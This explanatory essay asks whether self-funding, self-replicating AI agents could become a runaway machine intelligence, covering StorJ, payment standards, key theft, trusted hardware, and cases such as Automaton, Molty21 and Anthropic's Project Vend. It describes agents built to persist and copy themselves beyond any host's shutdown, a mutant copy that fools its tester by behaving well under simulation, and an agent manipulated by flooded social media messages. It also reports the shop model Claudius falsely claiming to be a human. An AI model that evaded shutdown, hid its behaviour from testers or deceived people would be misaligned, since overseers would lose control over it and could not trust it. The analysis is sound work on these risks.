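# Could open-source self-sustaining agents become a runaway machine intelligence?

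## What is a self-sustaining agent, and why is it compared to Skynet?

A self-sustaining agent is a computer program that earns enough money to pay its own running costs, without a human sponsor. It sells something over the internet, such as file storage or freelance programming, takes payment in a digital currency, and spends the income on the computers it runs on. If money is left over, it may also pay for replication, setting up a working copy of itself on another machine. Programmers have discussed the idea since the late 1990s. One long-standing worry is that such a program, once its code is free for anyone to run, could grow into something like Skynet, the hostile machine intelligence of the Terminator films.

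Most agents today combine a language model with a scaffold. The language model is a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text. It supplies the reasoning by taking in a description of the situation and writing out what to do next. The scaffold is ordinary code that sends the model this description, carries out the action the model has written, such as a web search or a payment, records the result, and then repeats the process.

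Open-source code is code that anyone may read, copy, change and run. An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone can download and run. People often confuse the two, but the difference matters for the Skynet question because an agent can have a fully open-source scaffold and still rent its language model from a company that keeps the parameters private.

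An agent keeps its money in a wallet, a set of cryptographic keys that lets whoever holds them spend a digital currency. A program can hold this money as easily as a person can, because spending it requires only the keys and not the proof of identity a bank would ask for. The host, the person or company whose computer the agent runs on, can switch that computer off no matter how much money the agent has.

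*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a related but stricter kind of agent, which must work without real-time human oversight, acquire and spend enough to keep itself running, move or copy itself between computers so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and change its behaviour or tools when conditions change. The paper arranges these abilities in levels. At level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything. At level 2, the agent breaks even, meaning its expected income covers all its running costs, but it still depends on one host. Level 3 adds replication, and level 4 adds adaptation. A program needs only level 2 to count as self-sustaining.

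### From a mailing list to bitcoin

In January 1998 Adam Back, a British cryptographer, wrote to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of people who hoped to protect privacy with cryptography, about services that somebody might want to shut down. These were remailers, which forward email with the sender's name removed, and eternity servers, which keep documents online despite attempts to delete them. Back (1998), in *autonomous agents*, suggested a market in which computer owners would charge for processor time, data traffic and storage, and would run any program that paid. Each service would become a set of agents that had to fund their own spread. An agent could send its profits to its creator or "use the profits to self propagate".

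Back saw the problem immediately and asked, "Would you let a bot of this sort loose on your system?" A program confined to a sandbox, a restricted area that isolates it, can do little useful work because it cannot connect to other machines. If it could connect, it could earn its upkeep by breaking into computers and sending stolen documents to its operator. Back rather liked the legal confusion this would create. If computer owners aren't expected to vet every program on their machines, the operator of an unwelcome service can spread his risk across many owners.

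His scheme assumed a form of money that a program could hold. Bitcoin, whose software appeared in 2009, supplied one. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, the legal scholar Bayern (2014) argued that before bitcoin a program had no convenient and legal way to take payment except on behalf of a person or a company. With bitcoin it could charge customers and pay suppliers as if it were in business for itself. Bayern wrote that some programmers would build such a business and give it away for the technical challenge, and others because they would prefer a service that charged only what it cost to run. He could easily imagine an open-source developer writing the first version and future customers helping to fund its launch.

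The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* article credits the first description of a bitcoin-using agent to a forum member called julz, in a 2011 discussion titled "Bitcoin the Enabler—Truly Autonomous Software Agents Roaming the Net". Gregory Maxwell, a bitcoin developer, joined the discussion with an example, a file-storage program he named StorJ. The storage company Storj later took its name from Maxwell's concept, according to Hypepotamus' *Startup Storj Rethinks Object Storage with Their Open Source Network*, but it is a startup led by people.

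### How StorJ would work

*StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) starts with a simple business, a program that sells file storage. A customer sends enough bitcoin to cover 24 hours of storage and one download, then sends the file. Every day of storage and every byte transferred reduces the balance. When the balance falls below zero, the program refuses downloads, and if it stays there too long, the program deletes the file. Anyone who wants a file to stay online can top up its balance. Maxwell thought that a well-made service like this would need no maintenance and would always find customers.

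StorJ could then use its revenue to rent a second server and copy itself there, and the copy could later do the same. Some hosting companies already took bitcoin and let customers rent a server through an electronic interface, with no human on either side of the sale. Each copy would set prices based on its own costs, so copies with cheap hosting would win customers from copies with expensive hosting.

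In Maxwell's design, StorJ cannot find new hosting companies by itself, "due to a lack of sufficiently powerful AI", so it has to buy that knowledge from people. When it has saved enough to reproduce, it publishes a request for proposals, seeking the best offer for a script that tells it how to install itself on a new host and survive there. StorJ also cannot tell a good script from a fraudulent one, so Maxwell requires whoever offers the script to put up the full cost of the new copy and something extra, on terms that make cheating unprofitable.

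The parent program tests its copy, which Maxwell calls the child, before giving it much responsibility. It pays the new host the minimum to get started and runs a series of checks. If the child passes, the parent begins to send it customers. At first the parent relays their traffic so that it can monitor the child's behavior, and later it sends them directly. The child pays the parent a share of its profits. If the child stops paying, or if customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds. If the child performs well for long enough, the parent repays the human investor with interest and gives the child control of itself.

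Maxwell also allowed for changes to StorJ's own code. A person might offer a modified version of StorJ along with a script for a new host. The parent could first test the new version in a simulation, and the design could make some rules permanent, such as an accounting process that nobody can alter. Maxwell admitted that it is very hard to stop code from detecting a simulation and behaving well until it gets out. But he thought the parent had little to lose, since it risks only one child and could be more cautious about sending customers to "mutant" children than to exact clones. He suggested that StorJ could improve over many generations as such changes accumulated, although no single copy would have any real ability to improve itself.

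Finally, if a host changes its interface in a way StorJ cannot handle, the program sets up copies of itself elsewhere, moves its wallet and data to hosts where earlier copies have lasted a long time, and lets the original shut down. Maxwell concluded that StorJ could run indefinitely without a human controlling it, would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool", and would be "the first digital lifeform deserving of the name".

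The essay itself gives reasons for caution about such a large claim for a file-storage service. Whenever the program needs to understand something new, it pays a person to do so. It can buy a graphic design and measure whether customers respond better to it, but it cannot judge what makes a design good. The Bitcoin Wiki's volunteers more bluntly called agents "merely dumb programs" that humans could easily cheat, and wrote that people would have to write any new code an agent needed. An agent that didn't earn enough to cover its expenses would disappear when its balance ran out and the hosting company deleted its account.

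### Self-owning cars and Skynet

Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer and bitcoin developer, extended the idea from files to taxis. In his thought experiment, which he explained in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?*, a driverless car belongs to nobody. It bids for passengers, pays for its fuel, insurance and repairs, and keeps a small reserve. It hires human programmers to improve its software and tests an update on half of its rides before adopting it. Cars with surplus earnings pool their money to order a new car from a factory, and the new car pays them a share of its profits until it has repaid what Hearn called a "birth loan". A car that cannot find enough passengers runs out of fuel, goes bankrupt and becomes scrap.

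Hearn said this required little intelligence. "We're not assuming any kind of Skynet-style artificial intelligence," he told the BBC. In the same coverage, David Bailey, a car industry expert at Aston Business School, objected on commercial grounds. He expected large fleet operators to out-compete any car that owned itself because they could buy and build more cheaply.

In the Terminator films, Skynet is a military computer network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down. It then uses an army of machines to hunt the survivors.

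Skynet only loosely resembles a self-sustaining agent. In the early films it earns no money; the armed forces pay for it and connect it to their weapons. A closer match is the program in Daniel Suarez's 2006 novel *Daemon*, which keeps operating after its creator dies and has access to his fortune through shell companies it controls. According to Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World*, Brito thought bitcoin had brought such a program a step closer to reality. The program in *Daemon* is no less violent than Skynet, since it recruits people to commit murders, but it works through money, which is the one thing a self-sustaining agent certainly has.

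People still compare agents to Skynet, often because of what the agents write. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, many of them built with the open-source program OpenClaw. Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that posts about overthrowing humans led some readers to compare the site to Skynet, and that experts considered such panic premature. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School pointed out that language models have learned from both online forums and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on a forum will write something full of science-fiction themes. Nobody could verify which posts came from agents and which from people posing as them. OpenClaw agents also run on their users' own hardware. The posts were therefore poor evidence that an agent could support itself, let alone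 threaten anyone.

### Four separate claims

The fear of a runaway agent contains several claims, and they are easier to judge apart.

1. The agent persists. It keeps running after its maker has stopped paying for it.
2. It multiplies. It sets up copies that also keep running.
3. It becomes more intelligent.
4. It acts against people.

None of these guarantees the next. For example, a storage program could pay the rent on a single server for years and never copy itself. Qu and colleagues place this case at their level 2, and they note that anyone who shuts down that server stops the agent, however much money it has.

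A program does not become more intelligent by copying itself, either. Bayern gives the example of worms, programs that spread from computer to computer with no direct human oversight. A worm can infect a million machines and be no more intelligent than it was on one. The same is true of StorJ as long as it makes exact clones. A thousand clones are no better at finding a new hosting company than the original, and they all still need a person to sell them a script.

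An agent could also become more intelligent without turning against people. Hearn's cars would get better at finding passengers, and he proposed programming them to make modest profits. Qu and colleagues likewise analyse agents that improve their methods but keep the goal their developer set. A goal such as making money could still lead a capable agent to cause harm, but greater ability alone does not show whether it would.

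The four claims also don't have to become true in order. A worm multiplies without paying for anything, because it takes computing time from its victims. The burglar program that worried Back in 1998 needs hardly any intelligence to act against people. So an agent could do serious damage even if three of the four claims were false or only weakly true of it, and that would be a problem for the police and security engineers. The Skynet scenario, by contrast, requires all four to be true of the same program, and strongly enough that people cannot stop it.

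### What language models changed

For the early designers, the third claim was by far the weakest. Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum network, explained the difficulty in *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (2013). A program can easily use an online service whose interface its author has described to it, but it would struggle to discover new services, to cope when an interface changes or the company behind it closes, and to rewrite its own code. The only solution Buterin saw was to rely on humans. He gave the same answer to people who feared an "evil heartless robot", arguing that such a program would have to hand over to humans the work that called for the most freedom and creativity.

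Language models have taken over part of that work. Qu and colleagues point out that agents built on them can browse the web, write and run code, and call on outside services. If a hosting company changes its interface, a modern agent can look up the new instructions, write a new script and try it, whereas a StorJ with fixed rules cannot adapt. The agent may well get this wrong, and Qu and colleagues regard reliable self-modification as an unsolved problem, but it no longer has to wait for a human to sell it a fix. Maxwell's vision of software as a peer has returned with this new ability. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents that hold their own wallets and act as "genuine economic peers to humans".

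The code itself has stayed short, as the programming tool mini-SWE-agent shows. Its makers also run SWE-bench, a test in which an agent has to repair faults in real software projects. They had spent more than a year on an elaborate scaffold, because earlier language models were good at conversation but needed a lot of help to do anything else. In July 2025 they reported that about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more to start the program and connect it to a model, were enough to solve 65 percent of the problems in the test's human-checked set with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With Google's later Gemini 3 Pro, the tool reached 74 percent, according to the package description of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The test has since turned out to contain many faulty problems, so the scores are not an exact measure of skill. They still illustrate that nearly all of the ability comes from the model, since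 the small program contains no knowledge of how to repair software.

Anyone who read StorJ's code could list everything it was able to do. Hearn counted this as a selling point, because a computer can prove to a business partner which software it is running, so the partner can't be cheated. That assurance is much weaker with a modern agent. The scaffold may be open and only a page or two long, but you can't tell from reading it what the agent will do, because the decisions come from billions of parameters that nobody can read in the same way.

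The agent also relies on a language model that somebody else trained and paid for, and neither earning money nor copying itself makes that model more capable. When a company releases a better model, an agent may become more capable in an afternoon by changing the model name in its settings. It loses its ability to reason just as quickly if the company closes its account, unless it can afford a computer powerful enough to run an open-weight model.

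## How would a program pay its own bills and pay for copies of itself?

A self-sustaining agent must earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues divide the spending into five costs. Over a period such as a month, an agent breaks even if

> expected revenue ≥ model + tools + server + transaction fees + failed attempts

The model cost covers either paying a company for each call to the agent's language model or renting a computer powerful enough to run an open-weight one. Tools are outside services such as paid search or market data. The server is the ordinary machine that runs the scaffold and stores the agent's files. Transaction fees go to the network that processes digital-currency payments. The last item covers model calls and tool fees for unsuccessful work.

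Failed attempts can ruin an agent's budget. If each attempt at a job costs $1 and nine in ten succeed, the agent spends about $1.11 per finished job. If only one in ten succeeds, it spends $10, and the customer still pays the same price. Qu and colleagues point out that agents are especially likely to fail on long jobs, because they build on their own earlier output and a small mistake near the start can spoil everything after it. They also note that no good benchmark measures an agent's revenue and costs together. You therefore can't tell from a high score on a skill test whether the agent would make money.

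"Expected" means on average, so an agent can still run out of money in a bad month. An agent that earns $480 every other month averages $240 a month, but without savings it cannot pay for its server in the months when it earns nothing. Qu and colleagues therefore assume that the agent keeps a reserve. They also argue that breaking even is easier than it sounds, because one narrow line of work may be enough, even if it pays only some of the time, and falling model prices will make more kinds of work profitable. This is plausible, although cheaper models also let the agent's competitors charge less.

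### A worked budget

The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Each month an agent spends $150 on its model, $20 on a server, $10 on tools, $5 on fees and $30 on failed attempts, for a total of $215. For comparison, Qu and colleagues cite an operating cost of about one dollar an hour, under certain settings, for M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. At that price, $150 would run the model for about five hours a day, and running it around the clock would cost about $720 a month.

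Suppose the agent earns $240 a month. It breaks even, with $25 to spare. To start a copy, it has to give the copy enough money to run on until it finds customers of its own. The Bitcoin Wiki calls this a "starter pack of coins". If the starter pack is two months' costs, or $430, the agent needs about 17 months to save it. If it earned $430 a month instead, it would have $215 to spare and could pay for a copy after two months. Revenue in the second case is about 80 percent higher, but copying is more than eight times as fast, because only the surplus pays for copies:

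> months to save for a copy = starter money ÷ (monthly revenue − monthly costs)

| Monthly revenue | Surplus after $215 of costs | Months to save $430 |
|---|---|---|
| $215 | $0 | never |
| $240 | $25 | about 17 |
| $300 | $85 | about 5 |
| $430 | $215 | 2 |
| $645 | $430 | 1 |

So the agent's profit margin determines how fast it can copy itself, and a thin margin is easily lost. The agent that earns $240 loses its surplus if revenue falls by a little over a tenth, or if the price of its model rises by a sixth. If the model cost instead fell from $150 to $100 and nothing else changed, total costs would be $165, and the agent could save two months' costs, or $330, in about four and a half months instead of 17. A company that rents out language models could therefore speed up or stop an agent's copying by changing its prices, even without knowing that the agent exists.

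If every copy did as well as the original and nobody removed any of them, the number of agents would double every 17 months with monthly revenue of $240 each, and every two months with $430. After three years there would be four agents in the slow case and more than 260,000 in the fast one. The larger number is unrealistic because customers would have to pay those agents a total of about $113 million a month, all for the same service. Long before that, competition among the copies would push prices down until the surplus was small again or gone.

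### What a copy needs besides money

Breaking even brings an agent only to level 2 of Qu and colleagues' scale. To reach level 3, it must also be able to rent a new machine, move its keys, instructions and memory there, and resume work without help. Each copy then earns its own money and can make further copies, unlike the extra servers a company rents to run the same program. At level 4, the agent monitors its results, proposes a change to its own methods, tests it, adopts it, and reverses it if the results get worse. This adds to the bills, because the agent must pay to run the model for every test, and many tests will produce no improvement.

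Who keeps the copies' earnings depends on how their wallets are set up. In one arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe, every copy has its own wallet and keeps all of its income, so the developer has no profit or control. Alternatively, all the copies share one wallet set up by the developer, who can take the profits and prevent further copying by withdrawing the money. A compromise gives each copy a private wallet and sends part of any surplus above a set amount to a wallet it shares with the developer, much like a tax.

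Qu and colleagues expect developers to start with the arrangements that pay them, which would slow copying. If the developer takes half of the $215 surplus in the example, the wait for a new copy doubles from two months to four. Other things being equal, agents whose makers take no money would multiply fastest, and Qu and colleagues think some people will release such agents as experiments.

### Money without a legal identity

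A program cannot sign a contract with a bank as a person or a company can. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reviews the legal position and reports interviews with thirteen people who have experience of agents that hold their own wallets. The law does not recognise such an agent as a person with rights and duties, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime. If an agent uses a bank account, the account belongs to somebody else, and either the owner or the bank can end the agent's access.

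A wallet avoids this difficulty, because the network checks only that the right key has signed a payment. Qu and colleagues add that the network's own rules give nobody a way to disable a wallet, although the company that issues a particular currency may be able to freeze it.

A program can spend the money in its wallet only with suppliers that accept that currency. Qu and colleagues name services that sell access to language models for digital currency, and they report that some cloud companies are beginning to sell computing the same way. For suppliers that accept only ordinary money, the Bitcoin Wiki proposed brokers that would open accounts, pay the bills, and resell the capacity to agents for bitcoin.

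### Payments between machines

Much of what an agent buys or sells is very cheap, such as a single search or a weather forecast, and card networks handle such small payments badly. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the payment company Stripe, whose standard American rate for an online card payment is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents. On a one-cent sale, the fee would be about thirty times the price. The seller also commonly waits one to three business days for the money.

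Coinbase, a digital-currency exchange, introduced a payment standard called x402 in May 2025, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026). It is named after 402, "Payment Required", a status code that web servers can send in reply to a request. The code had gone almost unused for decades.

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) illustrates the standard with an agent buying weather data. The agent sends an ordinary web request, and the weather service replies with code 402 and a price, such as 0.01 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed permission to take one cent from its wallet. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and carries out the transfer, and the service sends the data.

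The agent could already pay with a wallet, but x402 gives it a common way to learn the price and deliver the payment. StorJ had to buy a separate script for each new hosting company. An agent that uses x402 can pay any seller that follows the standard, including one it has never dealt with.

Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) described x402 in April as one of at least two competing standards. In July the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that looks after open-source projects, announced that x402 would be governed by a new body with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. The standard now supports cards as well as stablecoins, but a card is tied to a person or company with a bank account, so only stablecoin payments help an agent that has no sponsor.

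The sums are still tiny. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain network, in about 30 days up to early August 2026. They totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. There were 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, so the average seller took in about $7.60 for the month, which wouldn't pay for the $20 server in the worked budget. The entire amount would have covered the costs of about 3,000 agents like the one in the example.

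Some sellers will have earned far more than the average, and Jin and colleagues measured only one currency on one network. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks exactly like any other transfer on the blockchain that uses the same form of signed permission, so counting all such transfers gives only an upper limit on x402 payments. Jin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting only payments that went through known facilitators, but those payments could have come from independent agents, companies' software or programmers running tests.

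An agent can now collect payments easily, but it still has to find customers. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), whose figures extend into 2026, reports 3,198 transfers worth $108,700 on one x402 payment route in December 2025, and 240,098 transfers worth $326 in March 2026. It attributes the December total to circular transfers and the March total to automated calls worth a fraction of a cent each, and concludes that neither month contained genuine economic activity.

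It can also lose money in the process. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* found that a buyer cannot verify that the facilitator is doing its job correctly, and can pay and receive nothing. Jin and colleagues found bug reports of the opposite fault, in which a seller's software delivered the work even though the payment never went through. An agent would have to absorb such losses as part of its failed attempts, because it could not complain to a bank or go to court as a human business can. With only $25 to spare each month, it could not absorb many.

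### The host can read the keys

All of this assumes that the agent's money is safe on the machine where it runs. The computer scientist Andrew Miller disputed that on the Bitcoin Wiki in August 2012 (Amiller 2012, *Talk:Agent*). He pointed out that an agent must sign its payments with a secret key, so the key must be on the computer that runs it. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key from its memory and take the money.

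The agent would need to scramble its code so that the host could run it, and it could sign payments, without the host learning the key. Cryptographers call this program obfuscation. Miller cited a 2001 proof by Boaz Barak and colleagues that no general method for it can exist. They constructed programs that reveal a secret to anyone who has the code, however it is scrambled. The proof rules out the all-purpose protection an agent would want before moving to a stranger's computer, though a particular program might still be able to hide its key.

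Miller thought a reduced form of StorJ could work despite this objection. A program can safely rent storage from a stranger, because it can encrypt its files first and the stranger never needs to read them. But a computer rented to run the program has to work with its secrets in usable form. StorJ could therefore run on one trusted machine and rent disk space elsewhere, but it could not safely set up copies of itself on rented servers. Miller considered the talk of an artificial life form misleading and wanted the page heavily reworded or removed.

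The risk of theft depends on the host. A large cloud company has little reason to rob a customer of a few hundred dollars, since it would put its reputation at risk. The Bitcoin Wiki described a greater risk from people who make attractive offers to agents and wait for the money to arrive. In the worked example, a new copy arrives with $430 and pays $20 a month for its server, so a dishonest host could steal more than it would earn from 21 months of rent. The danger is greater if all the copies hold the key to a shared wallet, because one dishonest host could then empty it.

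A parent could reduce the loss by sending money to its copy in small instalments, much as StorJ was meant to test its children before relying on them. But a copy with almost no money has little time to find customers, and the host can still steal each instalment as it arrives.

### Trusted hardware

The main reply to Miller relies on processors that can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area isolated from everything else on the computer. Hu and colleagues explain that neither the operating system nor the computer's administrator can read or alter what happens inside it. Intel and AMD make server processors with this feature, and Nvidia has added it to some of the chips that run language models.

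The agent's parent must also verify that the protected area exists and contains the right program. The processor makes this possible by producing a remote attestation, a signed statement that includes a digital fingerprint of the code inside. The signature traces back to a key the manufacturer controls. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of the published source code and compare it with the one in the statement.

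Long before agents had language models, the Bitcoin Wiki described how a parent could use this. The parent sends its code to the new machine without any money. The copy starts inside the protected area and creates its own secret key there, so the host can never see it. The copy then sends back an attestation and the address of its new wallet. The parent checks the attestation and only then transfers the starter money.

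As an experiment, programmers from Flashbots and the AI company Nous Research built TEE_HEE, a working agent with its own wallet and its own account on the social network X. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* explains that the account password and wallet key were generated inside the protected area, where the builders could not read them. The builders programmed the agent to reveal the account's credentials to them after seven days. They could also stop it at any time by cutting the power to the one machine it ran on, because trusted hardware can keep a host from reading or changing a program but cannot make the host keep running it.

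Builders often call such systems "trustless", meaning that no user has to trust any single party. Hu and colleagues observe that the technology "often merely relocates trust", to code, hardware or the people who govern it. TEE_HEE, for instance, depended on an outside service to run its language model honestly. A dishonest provider could not steal the key, but it could change the model's answers and so influence what the agent did with its money. An agent could avoid this by running an open-weight model inside the protected area, but it would have to rent far more expensive hardware, leaving less money for copies.

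The hardware doesn't protect an agent from its own mistakes, either. A developer whom Hu and colleagues interviewed described an attack on an agent in Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that breed and compete. People flooded the agent's social media feed with messages about a digital token until the agent believed it owned the token. If such messages persuade an agent to make a bad payment, the hardware will still sign it with the protected key.

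Above all, everyone involved has to trust the processor, and recent research gives reasons for doubt. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD server systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. On the Intel systems, the stolen keys let them produce false attestations, so a program could appear to be in a protected area when it was fully exposed. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a host has, and Intel and AMD say that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that on one older generation of AMD server processors, software alone can extract the key material behind the attestations, so an attacker doesn't need physical access.

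These attacks matter less in a well-guarded data centre, where the cloud company doesn't want to attack its own machines and keeps strangers away from them. Chuang and colleagues report that operators of trusted hardware have begun to check whether a machine is in such a data centre before they accept its attestation. An agent that follows the same rule protects its wallet from hobbyists who tamper with hardware, but it can run only on machines whose owners and locations are known.

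## Has any agent supported itself so far?

Agents have bought servers and made sales, and one has become rich in digital tokens. But none of the agents described here has a published record of covering all its running costs with money from customers. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues wrote that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods was still limited.

Income from sales is much stronger evidence that an agent can keep paying its bills than a sponsor's gift or a jump in the price of a token it holds. All three can cover this month's bills, but a sale is evidence that the agent can do something people will pay for, and they may pay for it again next month.

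### The Delft students' agent

Three students at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands made an early attempt. *Autonomous Self-replicating Code* (Bakker, v.d. Berg and Boodt, 2016) describes a program that would sell a file-sharing service, rent new servers with the proceeds and install itself on them. The students wrote it for Tribler, an anonymous file-sharing program developed at the university, and put the code in a public repository named Skynet2.0.

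Tribler relied on exit nodes, computers that connect its anonymous network to the ordinary internet. Running one carries a legal risk, because if a Tribler user downloads a pirated film, the request appears to come from the exit node. Tribler kept all of its own exit nodes at one hosting company, so a complaint to that company could have shut them all down. The students wanted to spread exit nodes over many hosts and have each one cover its own costs.

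An exit node earned "multichain", a record of how much data it had uploaded for other people. The idea was that users would want this credit because Tribler might one day give better service to people who had uploaded a lot. The agent would sell its credit for bitcoin on an online market that another group of students was building. It would use the bitcoin to secure a new server for itself first, then buy servers for its children if it had money left. An agent that could not afford to continue would send its remaining money to its parent.

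The students found no hosting company that both accepted bitcoin and had an interface for programs to order servers, so their agent used a web browser to fill in the order forms as a person would. It had to invent temporary email addresses, and some companies banned the students' IP address after early attempts.

The first prototype bought a server, using a wallet that the students had filled, and installed itself there with a new wallet. The second was supposed to do this over several generations, choosing among five hosting companies. Each new copy would be slightly more likely to buy from the company that hosted it. If all five companies started with a 20 percent chance, one purchase would raise the chosen company's chance to about 24 percent. If a company kept shutting servers down, few copies would survive there to pass on a preference for it.

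That trial never properly started. The money arrived late, and one of the hosting companies changed its website, which broke the agent's ordering script. Tribler did not want to put in more money until the students had fixed the problem, and by then they had run out of time. The third prototype, the only one meant to sell anything, was never finished because the market wasn't ready.

The Delft agent therefore earned nothing. Even a working market would not have shown that it could support itself, because the students expected to create demand with another program that bought the credit automatically, and those purchases would have been a subsidy. Bakker and colleagues admitted that multichain had "no proven value" and that the system would never work unless people actively wanted to buy it.

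The students also ran exit nodes on their spare rented servers. They had expected the host with the lowest price per gigabyte to be the best. One company banned their server for copyright infringement in less than a day, after it had uploaded only about 150 gigabytes. Another kept their server running at about 150 gigabytes a day, even though they exceeded the advertised data limit sixfold. An agent comparing advertised prices could not have foreseen either outcome.

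### Truth Terminal's tokens

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a digital-currency wallet. In October 2025 the BBC called it a "crypto millionaire" in a headline. Qu and colleagues describe it as a partial form of self-sovereign agent and an example of developers already using such agents to bring in revenue.

They also note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a meme coin. This is a token, often based on an internet joke, whose price depends on little besides how much attention it gets. Buyers mostly hope to resell it for more, unlike people who buy file storage, who use it and may need more next month. An agent selling a meme coin can make a great deal of money while the excitement lasts, but nothing afterward.

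A windfall of a million dollars in stablecoins could still keep an agent running for more than 380 years, given the $215 monthly bill in the worked budget. Token speculation may therefore be enough to keep a program running after its maker stops paying. It is a much worse basis for replication, because people are excited about a famous chatbot for its novelty, and a thousand copies cannot all be novel.

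### Automaton, and what its creator claims

In February 2026 Conway Research released *Automaton*, an open-source agent introduced as "the first AI that can earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". When it first runs, the program creates a wallet, uses it to sign up for an account, and starts work on a "genesis prompt", the initial instruction from its creator. On every turn, the scaffold shows the language model how much money is left. The model can run commands on a rented Linux machine, register web domains, make payments and edit the agent's own code.

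An automaton that does well can rent another machine, put money in a child's wallet and write the child's first instruction. The project's central rule is "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The scaffold enforces this in four steps:

| State | What the automaton does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses one of the best models and all its abilities |
| Low on funds | Switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks |
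| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible while looking for income |
| Dead | Stops, because its balance is zero |

This is a sensible way to make money last, but a cheaper model will probably fail at more jobs, which could make the automaton less able to earn when it is already short of money.

People are still involved in running Conway Research's automatons, although the project promises that no human operator is required. A creator can top up an automaton's balance with one command, and the example in the documentation adds $5. The automatons run on Conway Cloud, the project's own hosting service, and the project's founder, who uses the name Sigil, announced the purchase of more servers for them. They also depend on rented models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

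The documentation explains how an automaton is supposed to earn a living, but neither it nor *Position*, a critical analysis by the AI safety group COAI Research, gives figures for what any automaton has earned. COAI Research strongly objects to making an agent's survival depend on money, but it thinks current versions probably can't cause serious harm. It is concerned about the kind of system the code could lead to. The release therefore shows that anyone can download a program designed to support itself, but we would need the program's accounts to know whether it does.

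### The agent that bought a child

That same month, a New Zealand bitcoin enthusiast named Roland Bewick announced that his OpenClaw agent, Molty21, had rented a server and bought language-model credits for a second agent, AuTomek, according to Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d'un agent IA OpenClaw*. Molty21 paid in bitcoin from a wallet made by the company Alby. Bewick said no human had intervened. PayPerQ, which sold the credits, called this its first documented case of an agent buying them by itself.

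The Delft agent needed a separate ordering script for each hosting company, and a change to a company's website could break the script. According to Bewick, Molty21 needed only a wallet and a language model to set up its services. It also paid for its child's access to a model, an expense the Delft agent never had.

But this was progress only in spending money. Cryptoast describes the bitcoin as Molty21's pocket money and reports no income for either agent. There is also some reason to be careful about the story, because the main account of it comes from a company's marketing agent. AuTomek went to work on marketing for Alby, the company whose wallet was used, and its first assignment was to write about its own creation. Cryptoast based its article on that post. PayPerQ's statement supports the account, but PayPerQ also had something to sell.

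### Two sets of accounts

Some agents, or people writing as agents, publish their finances. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, samiopenlife claims to be an AI agent with a budget of $30 a day. Its only income was $50 for building a bot for a client in its second week, which would have paid for less than two days of operation. Two publishing sites suspended or banned it, a third limited how often it could post, and it got no work from two job markets for agents. By the time of the post, it was asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays so that it could keep going.

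This is an anecdote, and nobody has checked the figures or established how much a human contributed to them. The problems it describes are still plausible. Finding customers took most of the effort, and the agent depended on websites that could remove it without explanation.

Qu and colleagues cite a more positive anecdote from LinkedIn, where Benavides reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. At that rate, it would earn about $870 a month, four times the costs in the worked budget. But the figures cover only one week, and Qu and colleagues don't say how much the agent spent. A publishing site that allows 2,000 automated posts in one week may also well stop allowing them within a month.

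### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's Project Vend is better evidence, because the company watched the business closely and reported its failures in detail. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The model, which they called Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

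Claudius lost money in the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

The second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could compare suppliers with a web browser. Anthropic also made it look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price to a customer, which was one of the most useful changes.

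Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave out more refunds and store credit. In one message, it calculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic thought the shop might have made money despite Cash's management. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of the same weaknesses, which is evidence against the idea that an agent could become reliable by having a copy of itself as a supervisor.

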